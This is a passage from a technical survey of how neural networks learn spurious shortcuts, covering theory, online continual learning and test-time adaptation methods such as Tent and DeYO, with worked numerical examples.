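In the regression, the shortcut stops determining the answer after enough steps, so starvation is only temporary. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined when a shortcut survives longer training. They deliberately studied easy tasks, in which the core feature determines the label, the spurious feature takes two values, and the two features are independent given the label. The simplest task, like the bottle regression, has four kinds of point.

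When a linear rule can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the *max-margin* classifier, which has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) of all linear classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1. For the four-point task, this classifier gives the spurious feature no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found two ways in which training still leads to a shortcut.

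What they call a *statistical skew* comes from stopping before the end, as every real training run does. Early steps build the correlation into the weights, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. The ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as

$$\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{\log t},$$

up to constants, where $p$ is the share of examples on which the spurious feature matches the label. The regression follows the same law, since $b$ levels off and $a$ grows like $\log t$. Squaring the number of steps only halves the ratio.

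To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues first built a dataset with one aligned and one opposed copy of every image, so the spurious feature carried no information. They then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the opposed ones ten to one. Because the duplicates added no new images, the max-margin classifier would have been the same for both datasets. Still, the networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and small photographs.

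A *geometric skew* can make even the max-margin classifier use the shortcut. Real core features, such as the shape of a digit, consist of many numbers, and a classifier that separates examples by shape needs a larger norm as the number of examples grows. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth but did not explain it; they suspect that larger datasets contain more unusual cases. A classifier can have a smaller norm if it uses the spurious feature for the many examples that agree with it and the shape for the few counterexamples.

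Let $r$ be the norm needed to classify only the counterexamples by the core feature, divided by the norm needed to classify all the examples that way. If the spurious feature is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_s$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies, in their simplified version of the theorem,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_s \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

With $r = 0.01$, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.8. Reversing that feature lowers the margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. When counterexamples are common, $r$ is close to 1 and the weight has to be close to zero.

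The theorems cover linear models, but Nagarajan and colleagues also used the geometric argument to explain failures in deep networks. In one experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were green. They traced the drop to the label's correlation with one component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person wouldn't see. Checking that a visible change is balanced across the classes may therefore not be enough to rule out a shortcut.

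### The role of noise and margins

Inputs also contain many details unrelated to either feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang et al., 2023) shows that this noise can make a shortcut permanent, even in a linear model with one core feature that predicts the label perfectly.

In one experiment, each input had 300 numbers. One was the label itself, one was a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time in training and had ten times the scale, and the rest were random noise. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, and its loss fell to about one billionth. On test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40%, and even 50,000 passes through the training data did not raise it above chance.

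The regression had memorised the counterexamples. About 100 of the 1,000 training examples contradicted the shortcut, and each had its own pattern of noise. A classifier can set its weights on the noise to the sum of those patterns, each multiplied by its example's label. The margin of every training counterexample then rises in proportion to the number of noise dimensions $d$, while the margins of the other examples change only by random amounts of order $\sqrt{d}$. The classifier can therefore use the shortcut for most examples and noise for the exceptions. Because the spurious feature has a large scale, it needs little weight, so this classifier can have a smaller norm than one that relies mainly on the core feature. Memorising the training counterexamples doesn't help with new ones, because their noise is different.

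Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut's scale is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples, so the size of modern networks isn't the only cause. Ahuja and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for the same kind of classifier because their analysis left out the noise dimensions.

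Puli and colleagues prove that, with fewer dimensions than examples, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same margin is the one that uses the core feature alone. Relying on the shortcut makes margins unequal, because it raises them where the shortcut agrees with the label and lowers them elsewhere.

Puli and colleagues tested the idea with four loss functions that discourage large margins. Averaged over only two runs each, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which gender is a spurious feature for hair colour. One of the four losses is the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from gradient starvation, so its success fits both theories. Puli and colleagues argue that their theory explains it better, because the penalty also works in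 their linear example, where an assumption of the starvation theorem doesn't hold.

Longer training would have different effects under the two accounts. In the bottle regression, more steps on the same window would eventually correct the model's error on every counterexample. In the noisy version, the model would already have memorised the counterexamples, so no gradient would be left to correct the rule.

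### A shortcut in front of an XOR rule

Most of these theorems describe linear models or networks that behave almost like them. A real network must also build its core feature from simpler inputs, and the gradient for doing so may depend on what the network has already learned. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the whole course of training in a small nonlinear network of this kind.

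Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they are equal. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, which are the counterexamples. The remaining numbers are noise, and every label is correct.

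The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and both layers of weights train together from small random values. LaBonte and Muthukumar use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise particular counterexamples as it could in Puli and colleagues' experiment. Training passes through three phases.

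1. **Alignment.** Each neuron has a weight on $x_3$ and an output weight that determines whether it pushes the answer towards $+1$ or $-1$. Within a very short time, the two weights have the same sign in every neuron, so that all neurons push the answer towards $x_3$.

2. **Rapid growth.** The weights on $x_3$ now grow exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow in proportion to their size, but the extra push that gets them started is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply $x_3$.

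3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The weight on the spurious feature changes approximately as

$$w_s^{(t+1)} - w_s^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_s^{(t)}\left(1 - \lambda - \sigma(\bar\gamma)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\gamma$ is the typical margin on examples that fit the shortcut. As this margin grows, $\sigma(\bar\gamma)$ approaches 1 and the shortcut's growth slows down. The gradient for XOR shrinks roughly as $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, so it becomes exponentially small in the margin that the shortcut has produced.

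The main theorem says that, for some constant $C > 0$ and with probability approaching 1 as $d$ grows, the trained network satisfies

$$\text{accuracy where } x_3 = y \;\geq\; 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where } x_3 \neq y \;\leq\; d^{-C}.$$

For large inputs, the network is right on almost every example that fits the shortcut and wrong on almost every counterexample. Without the spurious feature, the same kind of network learns XOR with about the same amount of training. The network can therefore learn the XOR rule, but the shortcut prevents it from doing so in that time.

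The proof requires a correlation so strong that the share of counterexamples, $\lambda$, is much smaller than $1/\log d$, which means $\lambda$ must approach zero as the input size $d$ grows. Only the suppression phase needs this condition; the shortcut gets ahead early in training even when $\lambda$ is constant. Because the condition describes a limit, it doesn't give a safe percentage of counterexamples for any particular input size.

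For constant $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, which they call preliminary evidence. The simulations used 100 input numbers, ten neurons and batches of 5,000 examples. With 10% counterexamples, the XOR weights stayed heavily suppressed during the run. With a large enough share of counterexamples, the weight on $x_3$ first rose and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons learned the XOR rule. The network eventually classified both groups well but kept the shortcut, with some neurons specialised in XOR and others in $x_3$.

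The single-neuron calculation shows why counterexamples matter so much. The shortcut's margin settles at $\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where the effect of the counterexamples balances that of the other examples. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the margin is 2.94 and the factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.095. In the bottle regression, the shortcut also settles at 2.94, and the core feature's weight grows at a rate of 0.095 while it is still near zero.

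If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, the formula predicts that it will overtake the shortcut's weight at a training time (step size times number of steps) of about 27 with 5% counterexamples, 84 with 1% and 570 with 0.1%. The network can eventually learn the right rule from rare counterexamples, but an adaptation run may end long before then.

These results agree with earlier experiments. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that simpler or more strongly correlated spurious features slow the learning of core features, that separate subnetworks form for the two, and that networks retain the spurious feature even after fully learning the core one. It also reports that networks don't always learn the two in separate phases, which is a problem for correction methods that assume a network learns the shortcut first.

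The XOR model differs greatly from a deployed system. It has two layers, one core feature and one spurious feature, and its data come from a fixed distribution. It also starts from small random weights, whereas a model that adapts online has usually already learned something about the core feature.

### Where in the network a shortcut forms

Experiments on pretrained image networks come closer to that situation. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) asked which layers cause the loss of accuracy when a network learns a shortcut during further training. They divided each of four architectures into six blocks of layers and used three spurious features: a faint digit in the corner of a small photograph, the background in Waterbirds, and gender as a predictor of hair colour in CelebA.

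Shortcuts raised error rates considerably even though the networks began with useful features. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 tested on pictures with random backgrounds had an error rate of 2.1% when the training pictures also had random backgrounds. The rate was 8.5% when 15 of every 16 training pictures had a background chosen to match the label, and 18.2% when 127 of every 128 did.

To find the source of the extra errors, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained pairs of networks in parallel. The two networks shared some blocks, while the remaining blocks in one learned from clean data and those in the other from data with the spurious link. This allowed them to measure two effects:

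- **Encoding** is the extent to which a block's features lead later blocks to use the shortcut. If the early blocks come from clean training and the later ones still learn from skewed data, any drop in error shows how much the early blocks had contributed.
- **Forgetting** is the extent to which a block makes the core feature harder to use. Here the early blocks come from skewed training and the later ones learn from clean data. Any error that remains, beyond that of a fully clean network, is due to the early blocks.

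No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In general, earlier blocks encoded the spurious feature and later blocks forgot the core feature, but where the encoding happened varied. With the corner digit, a small vision transformer did about 80% of the encoding in its second and third blocks. With gender in CelebA, all four architectures did most of the encoding in the fifth block, perhaps because gender is more abstract than a mark in the corner.

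When the link was strongest, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting in every combination of dataset and architecture. By Tsoy and Konstantinov's definition, this share of the extra error disappears if the final layer is trained on clean data and the earlier layers on skewed data. "Forgetting" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the earlier blocks still carry most of the information about the core feature, which the final layer fails to use. This is also why retraining only the final layer can undo much of a shortcut.

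## What changes when labelled data arrive as a stream?

Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed dataset, whose examples can be used in any order and repeated as often as needed. A model that adapts online trains only on the latest window of data, and each update starts from the weights learned from earlier windows. These differences make some shortcuts easier to learn and others harder to remove, even when every label is correct and arrives promptly.

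### Chance associations in small windows

Suppose an update at the bottle plant uses ten labelled pictures, five of glass and five of plastic. Each picture also has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as a shadow on the left or a bright pixel in one corner. Each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the label and of the other features. The probability that a given feature appears in all the glass pictures and none of the plastic ones is $2^{-10}$, and the reverse pattern is equally likely. Either pattern predicts all ten labels. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 features does so is

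$$1-\left(1-2\cdot 2^{-10}\right)^{1000} = 1-\left(\tfrac{511}{512}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86.$$

On average, about two features match the labels perfectly, directly or inverted, and about 20 more are wrong on only one picture.

Larger windows quickly reduce this risk. With $n$ examples and $m$ features, the expected number of perfect matches is $m \cdot 2^{1-n}$. For 1,000 features, 18 examples bring the probability of any perfect match below 1%, and for a million features 28 are enough.

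The features of real pictures aren't independent, and a network doesn't respond to all of them equally, so 86% isn't an estimate for any actual system. A chance association in one window rarely recurs in the next, so if the model takes only one small step on each window, most of the resulting errors average out, as they do in ordinary training with small batches. The model is more likely to learn a chance association when it takes many steps on the same ten pictures.

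A window can also contain fewer independent observations than pictures. Suppose the plant's window holds 1,000 pictures from ten lorries, five carrying glass and five carrying plastic. If dirt on the lens, the position of the sun and the other irrelevant features stay constant while a lorry unloads, the window contains only ten independent observations of each feature. The probability of a perfect match is then 86% again, despite the 1,000 correct labels.

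### Local spurious features

Conditions can also last for a whole stage of training. *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives an example in which a model first learns to tell blue cars from yellow bikes, and later yellow cars from blue bikes. Colour separates the vehicles perfectly at each stage but does not predict the vehicle type when the two stages are combined.

Lesort calls colour a *local spurious feature* in this case. Write $c(D, z, y)$ for the correlation between a feature $z$ and a class $y$ in the data $D$. The feature is locally spurious in task $T_t$ if

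$$c(T_t, z, y) \gg c(T_t, z, y') \ \text{ for every other class } y' \text{ in the task},$$

but the same inequality fails for at least one other class in the full sequence of tasks. An ordinary spurious feature, in Lesort's scheme, predicts the label throughout training and fails only in the test data. A local one would mislead nobody who had all the data at once. During task $t$, however, the model has no access to the later tasks that would reveal which features last.

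In *Continual Feature Selection*, Lesort (2022) tested whether networks learn to ignore a spurious feature that keeps changing. Lesort divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into two classes, means of transport (including horses) and other animals. In each of ten tasks, Lesort added a tiny coloured square to the pictures, with a new colour for each class. The test pictures had no squares.

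After training on one task in which every picture had a square, a network was almost perfect on new pictures with squares but near chance on those without. Over the ten tasks, average accuracy stayed below 70% for every method tested, compared with 96.7% for a network trained without squares. Some networks learned a good rule but lost it as training continued.

When 75% or fewer of the pictures had squares, the best methods were instead plain fine-tuning, which trains on each new task with no protection against forgetting, and replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training. The network can classify a picture without a square only by using the object itself. Lesort considers a perfect correlation rare in a real stream, which is plausible for a long task but less so for a few minutes of data. Starting from a network pretrained on similar photographs also largely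 removed the problem, although a coloured square is an unusually easy feature for such a network to ignore.

In a second experiment, Lesort looked for local spurious features in collections of unmodified photographs of everyday objects, birds, flowers and pets. Lesort split each collection into five tasks with different classes and trained only a linear classifier, using fixed features from a pretrained network. During each task, the classifier chose only among that task's classes, and its weights for those classes were then frozen. It did well when tested on one task's classes at a time, but much worse when it had to choose among the classes of all five tasks.

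Lesort concludes that this drop occurred because the linear classifier had picked features that worked only within a task. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because nothing overwrote the old weights. The larger number of classes makes the test harder, but a classifier that compares each picture with the average of each class, and so selects no features, lost much less accuracy. Differences in the size of the weights between tasks didn't explain the drop either.

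This is good evidence that a model can seem to forget when it actually never learned a general rule, but it is weaker evidence about changes in the environment. A feature that separates cats from dogs may be sensible until lions appear in the data, whereas the yellow lamp was never relevant to the material of a bottle.

### High accuracy without looking at the picture

Labels can also cluster in time. If a lorry brings only glass, someone who repeats the last bottle's label will usually be right without seeing the next bottle. This can inflate *online accuracy*, the usual measure of success in online learning, which tests the model on the next examples in the stream just before it trains on them.

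In 2023, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, showed how badly this measure can mislead. Their "blind classifier" ignores the pictures and predicts the most common label among the last $k$ examples. They ran it on two large streams of photographs in order of time:

| Stream | Task | Best $k$ | Blind classifier | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
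| CGLM | Name one of 10,788 landmarks | 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
| CLOC | Find where a photograph was taken | 10 | 17% | 2% |

A network can exploit the same pattern by making recent labels more likely regardless of what the picture contains. To demonstrate this, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which trains just the last layer of a pretrained network, using only the most recent examples. It reached an online accuracy of 82% on CGLM, more than 30 percentage points above the best existing method they compared it with. But at the end of the stream, its accuracy on test pictures covering the whole period was only 5%.

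Their proposed replacement, *near-future accuracy*, leaves a gap of $S$ examples between training and testing. For a model with weights $\theta_t$, the score at time $t$ is

$$a_t = \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S}\right],$$

which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Setting $S=0$ gives online accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues increased $S$ until the blind classifier did no better than chance, which took 256 examples on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. They chose the smallest such gap because a longer one would let the environment itself change more between training and testing.

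With the gap, OverAdapt lost about 70 percentage points on CGLM. Networks trained on a uniform sample of all past examples scored about the same as before, and now scored well above it. The ranking had therefore depended on the metric. Methods designed to retain old knowledge also did well on near-future accuracy, which suggests that some of the apparent conflict between adapting and remembering came from how researchers measured adaptation.

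A blind classifier shows only that labels are predictable from other labels, not that a network has learned a spurious feature of the picture. A gap of 256 examples also doesn't remove a spurious feature that lasts for months. At the bottle plant, near-future accuracy would reveal a model that repeats the last label, but a model that used the yellow lamp would still score well until December.

Near-future accuracy has not become a universal standard. Later the same year, *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) repeated the warning about bursts of labels but still reported online accuracy, which it describes as well established. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) had already acknowledged that correlations over time in CLOC may have favoured simple replay in its own comparison. More recently, *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (Gu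 and Shi, 2025) proposed the Einstellung Rigidity Index, which includes a test with the suspected spurious feature masked.

### Transfer between tasks

Near-future accuracy also doesn't show whether a shortcut learned in one task affects another. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2024) calls this effect *bias transfer* and studies it from earlier tasks to later ones and the reverse.

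One of their datasets, based on CIFAR-100, divides small photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. To create a spurious feature, they turned some photographs grey. In the most skewed version of a task, 99% of the photographs in half the classes were grey and 99% of those in the other half were in colour. In the neutral version, every class had equal numbers of both. To measure reliance on colour, they switched correctly classified test photographs from grey to colour or colour to grey, and counted how many the model then got wrong.

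With plain fine-tuning, a skewed first task had little effect on a neutral second one. The share of answers that became wrong was 11.5%, compared with 10.7% after a neutral first task. The difference was larger for methods designed to prevent forgetting, and it mostly grew as they prioritised old knowledge more strongly. One of these methods, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, so it also protects any shortcut those weights implement.

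Lee and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the first task was neutral and the second skewed. Plain fine-tuning spread the new shortcut to pictures from the first task more than the other methods did, and methods that protected old knowledge limited this spread. How strongly a method protects old knowledge therefore affects which shortcuts spread. A bottle classifier that changes slowly would keep an old shortcut for longer, while one that changes quickly would also apply a new shortcut to old types of bottle.

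The effect also appeared in longer sequences. A skewed first task could increase reliance on colour in the tenth task even though the nine later tasks were neutral, especially when the method favoured retaining old knowledge. In a sequence of five tasks, reliance on colour in the last task rose with the number of skewed tasks before it. Different shortcuts could also accumulate. On photographs of faces, Lee and colleagues linked age to gender in one task and to smiling in the next, and in most cases the model relied more on both in a neutral third task.

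Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) reported an exception in an earlier version of the study, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*. With plain fine-tuning on faces, the gender shortcut from the first task did not persist in the second. They suggest that models forget some kinds of bias more easily than others. The labels may also have mattered. Both face tasks involved classifying people as young or old, so the neutral second task contained direct counterexamples to the gender shortcut. The tasks with grey photographs each had new classes, so they contained no counterexamples to the rule the model had learned for earlier classes.

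Methods that remember more do not always rely more on shortcuts overall. In a ten-task sequence with varying skews, plain fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 20.5%, and 52.9% of its correct answers became wrong when the colour changed. Replay with 2,000 stored pictures had an accuracy of 67.9%, and 25.6% of its correct answers became wrong. On an eight-task sequence of faces, the standard methods differed little from fine-tuning in measured bias.

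*Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* (Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2025) also supports the general finding that continual learners pick up shortcuts from skewed data. Some methods try to counter this during the stream. *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, DropTop, which is designed to adjust as the degree of shortcut bias changes.

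### Does continued training remove a shortcut?

If a model keeps learning, later data may contradict its shortcuts. AI safety researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. Optimists argue that a model that relies on a shortcut fails when its environment changes, and that further training on those failures teaches it a better rule. Sceptics answer that if the further training is still ERM, it rewards whatever predicts the label in the new environment. The model may then replace the old spurious correlation with a new one and perform well again until the next change.

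Both outcomes can arise in the noisy bottle example, where the match rates are 90% for the base and 95% for the tint. Suppose the link between tint and material reverses every 30 days, and the plant finds the best possible rule each night.

If it trains only on the latest day's pictures, the model always follows the tint. It is right 5% of the time on the first day after each reversal and 95% of the time on the other 29 days, an average of

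$$\frac{29 \times 95\% + 5\%}{30} = 92\%.$$

A model that used only the base would average 90%. Repeatedly learning a new shortcut therefore gives better online accuracy if the link lasts more than 18 days at a time, although the model does very badly for one day after each reversal.

If the plant instead trains on all the pictures it has collected, the tint's overall match rate drops below 90% on the second night after the first reversal. From then on, the best rule uses the base. The same stream can maintain a shortcut or remove it, depending on whether training combines data from different conditions.

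Some optimists also argue that, at scale, a model should discard shortcuts as it gets better at compressing its data. Each shortcut works only in some contexts, so a model would need many of them to fit a large and varied body of data, while the core feature works everywhere. This argument depends on the core feature being simpler than all the shortcuts together, which isn't guaranteed.

*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset that tests several of these claims. Each computer-generated picture shows four objects and is labelled "yes" if they include a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three tasks has its own spurious feature. In the first, every "yes" picture also contains a blue object and none of the "no" pictures do. The second task uses a metal object in the same way, and the third uses a large one.

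In the "strict" version, a spurious feature from one task can appear in either class in the other tasks. Write $g$ for the true rule and $c_1, c_2, c_3$ for the three spurious features. A rule $r$ that makes no mistakes on any of the tasks must then satisfy

$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3) \;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3).$$

A single rule that solves all three tasks must output "yes" when the true rule holds and at least one spurious feature (blue, metal or large) is present. It may output "yes" when the true rule fails only if all three features are present. No simple combination of these features meets both conditions, so the true rule is the natural solution.

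Busch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the strict version in several ways and tested it on pictures generated from the true rule alone:

| Training on the strict version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One task after another | 50.0% |
| One after another, with replay of 100 stored pictures | 51.0% |
| Each new task added to all the earlier data | 72.6% |
| All three tasks together from the start | 95.7% |

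A network trained on pictures without the spurious links reached 97.0%. Variety can therefore be enough, even though each task on its own has a perfect shortcut. But the same variety was much less effective when the tasks came in sequence, and adding a small memory barely helped. Busch and colleagues explain that a model that solved the first task by looking for blue keeps the information it needed for that rule, which may not be enough to recover the true one.

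The 72.6% result is more surprising, because by the third stage the network was training on exactly the same data as the one that reached 95.7%, and only its starting point differed. Longer training might have narrowed the gap, because the network had not fully learned the training tasks. It scored 86% to 91% on new pictures from them, compared with 98% to 99% for joint training. The second type of model, which first identifies the objects and their properties, showed almost no gap, scoring 69.9% with accumulated data and 70.8% with joint training.

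In the "disjoint" version, blue, metal and large objects appear only in the "yes" pictures of their own tasks, so the rule "blue, metal or large" is correct on every training picture. Even joint training reached only 50.0% test accuracy, which is chance, and methods that remembered all three tasks almost perfectly did no better. Three environments with three different spurious features weren't enough to rule out the combined shortcut, because none contained a counterexample to it. The result also counts against the argument from scale, at least for a small network, since the network learned three shortcuts instead of one rule that covered everything.

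Both datasets are artificial, and a sequence of three clearly separated tasks is far less varied than years of deployment. *Yearbook*, a collection of dated student portraits used for gender classification, provides a more natural case. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* reports that an online classifier's accuracy dropped in a period when male students' appearance changed sharply, as more of them wore long hair or afros. Accuracy later returned to nearly perfect, though more slowly when labels arrived late. The recovery fits the optimistic view, but a classifier that had merely learned the new hairstyles would also have recovered.

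## What happens when the model adapts without labels?

Without labels, a model has only its own predictions to learn from. Most test-time adaptation methods make those predictions more confident, which strengthens the features that produced them. This helps when the model relies mainly on core features, but otherwise it can entrench a shortcut.

### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that many later ones build on. It updates the model to lower the *entropy* of its predictions,

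$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the model is undecided and about 0.06 when it is 99% sure.

Tent changes less than 1% of the weights, all of them in the network's normalisation layers. These layers take each channel (one of the features that a layer computes) and rescale its value $x$ to

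$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\nu} + \beta.$$

Tent recalculates the channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\nu$ from each new batch of inputs. It then moves the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ one step in the direction that lowers the entropy. This step comes after the model has made its predictions, so it doesn't affect predictions until the next batch. Wang and colleagues left the other weights unchanged because those weights hold everything the model learned in training, and the training data may no longer be available. Tent therefore mostly strengthens or weakens existing features.

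Wang and colleagues chose entropy because confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs altered with noise, blur, fog and similar damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculating the means and standard deviations alone. For a model trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. When the model was instead trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, its initial error rate was 71.3%. Most of the predictions Tent reinforced were therefore wrong, and the error rate rose to 79.8%.

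### Why confidence strengthens a shortcut

Suppose a linear model with two classes computes the log-odds $a = \sum_i w_i v_i$ from the features $v_i$, and let $p = \sigma(a)$. One step of entropy minimisation changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, a\, p(1-p)\, v_i.$$

The formula for the step doesn't include the correct label. Since $a$ is positive when the model predicts the first class and negative when it predicts the second, the step strengthens every feature that supported the prediction and weakens every feature that opposed it.

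In the noisy bottle example, the best rule from the labelled window was $2.20\,c + 2.94\,s$, where $c$ is the base and $s$ the tint. Suppose the scale then breaks and the lamp starts switching on and off at random, so the tint no longer carries any information about the material. When the base and the tint agree, the model is confident and both weights rise by only $0.030\eta$. When they disagree, the model follows the tint with little confidence, so the step is larger. The weight on the tint rises by $0.163\eta$ and the weight on the base falls by the same amount. The two features now disagree on half the pictures, so on average the tint gains $0.096\eta$ and the base loses $0.067\eta$.

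The model starts to give the base less weight when the features disagree on more than about 15% of the pictures. They disagreed on 14% in the original window, so a small change in the environment would be enough to cause this.

If the two starting weights were swapped, so that the model began by following the base, the same calculation would strengthen the base and weaken the tint. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this better result in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*. They consider a linear classifier that has learned a spurious feature from labelled data, and assume that the feature is independent of the label in the new, unlabelled data. Entropy minimisation then drives the feature's weight towards zero. The proof uses a close approximation to the entropy. Minimising this approximation takes exactly the same steps as pseudo-labelling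 if the model relabels its inputs after each step.

The theorem needs a starting classifier that is fairly accurate on the new data and doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature. The core feature must also separate the data into distinct clusters without too many isolated extremes. Chen and colleagues give two examples of what can happen when these conditions don't hold. A classifier that ignores the core feature can lower its entropy simply by increasing the weight on the spurious one. A classifier with a low average entropy can also increase that weight if it is extremely confident about most inputs and unsure about a few. The inputs it is confident about contribute almost no gradient, so the uncertain ones determine the update.

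### Harmful samples

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) analyses how the updates go wrong when a spurious correlation changes. It describes each picture by core factors, such as the shape of a bird, and spurious factors, such as the background. After deployment, the spurious factors have zero or negative correlation with the label.

The paper calls an input *harmful* if an entropy-minimising step on it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. For a linear classifier that predicts $\hat y = \pm 1$ on an input with factors $v(x)$, the step changes the weights in proportion to $\hat y\, v(x)$. It therefore changes the score of any other input $x'$ in proportion to $\hat y\, v(x)\cdot v(x')$. Averaging over the new data from each class gives the condition for harm:

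$$\hat y\, v(x)\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid y=+1]-\mathbb{E}[v \mid y=-1]\Big) < 0.$$

A confident prediction can meet this condition, because confidence depends only on the total score, not on which factors contributed to it. Suppose the link between tint and material reverses, so that tint matches the label in only 5% of cases. The average glass bottle then differs from the average plastic one by $+1.6$ in $c$ and $-1.8$ in $s$. The model predicts glass with odds of 171 to 1 for a bottle with a thick base under yellow light. The expression above equals $1.6 - 1.8 = -0.2$, so an update is harmful even on the model's most confident kind of prediction.

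The condition involves the true labels, so it can't be checked during deployment. It also gives the direction of the change but not its size, and the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the steps small on very confident inputs. For confident predictions, the paper uses a simplified version that keeps only the factors in favour of the prediction. Under this version, there is no harm when the spurious correlation is exactly zero, as it is in the Waterbirds test set. The harm on that set must therefore come from inputs such as a landbird mistaken for a waterbird, which meets the full condition because its landbird features count against the prediction.

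In the worst group of Waterbirds, the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps of the pictures that the network classified with extreme confidence showed that it focused mainly on the bird when it was right and more on the background when it was wrong.

The paper then compared its own method, DeYO, with other adaptation methods. Two of these, EATA and SAR, are newer than Tent and skip uncertain inputs.

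| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.16% | 64.90% | 63.40% | 20.05% |
| Tent | 82.95% | 54.14% | 57.06% | 9.80% |
| EATA | 82.38% | 52.38% | 60.81% | 17.98% |
| SAR | 82.60% | 53.41% | 58.37% | 12.36% |
| DeYO | 87.42% | 73.92% | 78.24% | 67.39% |

On Waterbirds, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 percentage points but average accuracy by only 0.2 points. EATA and SAR, which skip uncertain inputs, didn't solve the problem and did slightly worse than Tent on Waterbirds. MEMO, which makes predictions consistent across altered copies of the same picture, had worst-group accuracies of 50.47% and 6.23%.

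These results show limits to how far the theorem by Chen and colleagues applies in practice. In ColoredMNIST, the link between colour and label reverses, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the Waterbirds test set, however, the background is independent of the kind of bird, as the theorem requires, and Tent still lowered accuracy on the worst group. The network may have relied too much on the background before adaptation. It also differs from the linear classifier in the proof, and Tent updates only a small part of the network.

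### Selecting inputs by shape

DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object", tests whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object. It cuts the picture into a grid of patches, usually four by four, and shuffles them. This destroys the object's shape but keeps its colours and local textures. DeYO then measures how far the probability of the original prediction $\hat y$ drops:

$$\text{PLPD}(x) = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{shuffled}}).$$

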